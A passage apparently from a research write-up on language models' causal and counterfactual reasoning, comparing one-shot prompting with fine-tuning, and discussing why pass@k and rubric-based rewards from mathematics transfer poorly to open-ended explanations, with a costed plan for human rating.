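| DeepSeek, counterfactual | 44.3 | 52.9 | 51.7 |

In five of the six cases, one example did at least as well as fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning lasted only about 32 weight updates. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly elicited what the models could already do. Qwen could already rewrite a story despite its score of zero, since a single example raised the score to 63.4.

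The models may have partly learned the format. A good counterfactual ending repeats most of the original ending, so a model that learns to copy more will get a higher BLEU score even if it hasn't understood the change.

The much larger amount of code in CodeLlama's training may have added more. With one exemplar each, CodeLlama still led Llama 2 by 77.2 to 49.9 on the counterfactual task, but its lead on the abductive task almost disappeared (7.5 to 7.3).

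### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

The pass@k experiments depend on a program that checks whether an answer is right. No such program exists for causal explanations, and a judge that makes occasional mistakes isn't a good substitute. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad explanations, a model that writes only bad ones will have a pass@64 of about 73%. Yes-or-no questions about whether one event caused another don't avoid the problem, because a model that guesses at random will have a pass@10 of 99.9%.

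Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. For open questions, researchers often replace the checker with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model applies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes how this extends reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. But *QUBRIC* (2026) found that loosely posed questions lead to vague criteria, and that the resulting rewards carry little information. "Why did Turkey lose working days to coal?" is specific, but a rubric for it would still have to define how many steps are enough.

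Gains in mathematics may also not carry over to open-ended tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared different combinations of training questions and rewards. Training on ordinary chat, with a model that scores the answers, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics didn't do the same for open-ended tasks, where training with an answer checker soon stopped helping and larger gains required a model that scores whole answers.

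Explanations also depend more on facts than mathematics problems do. A mathematics problem usually contains what the solver needs, so a model may solve it by trying many approaches. But a model can't explain what lysozyme does to bacteria unless it has learned this or guesses correctly, and the judge must then be able to verify the guess.

Physics is somewhere in between, because the solver has to decide which principle applies and which effects matter. In Yang's study, five starting models were right in 85% to 91% of the solutions they finished on a standard mathematics test, but in only 21% to 56% of those they finished on physics.

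The pass@k test could still be run on causal explanations if people did the judging. A researcher could sample a base model 64 times on each of 50 links from WikiWhy, do the same after fine-tuning, and have three people rate every explanation. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* reports a cost of $0.60 for three verdicts, so rating all 6,400 explanations would cost about $3,840. The raters would need to agree in advance on what counts as a complete explanation, since even a few lenient verdicts would inflate the score at k = 64.
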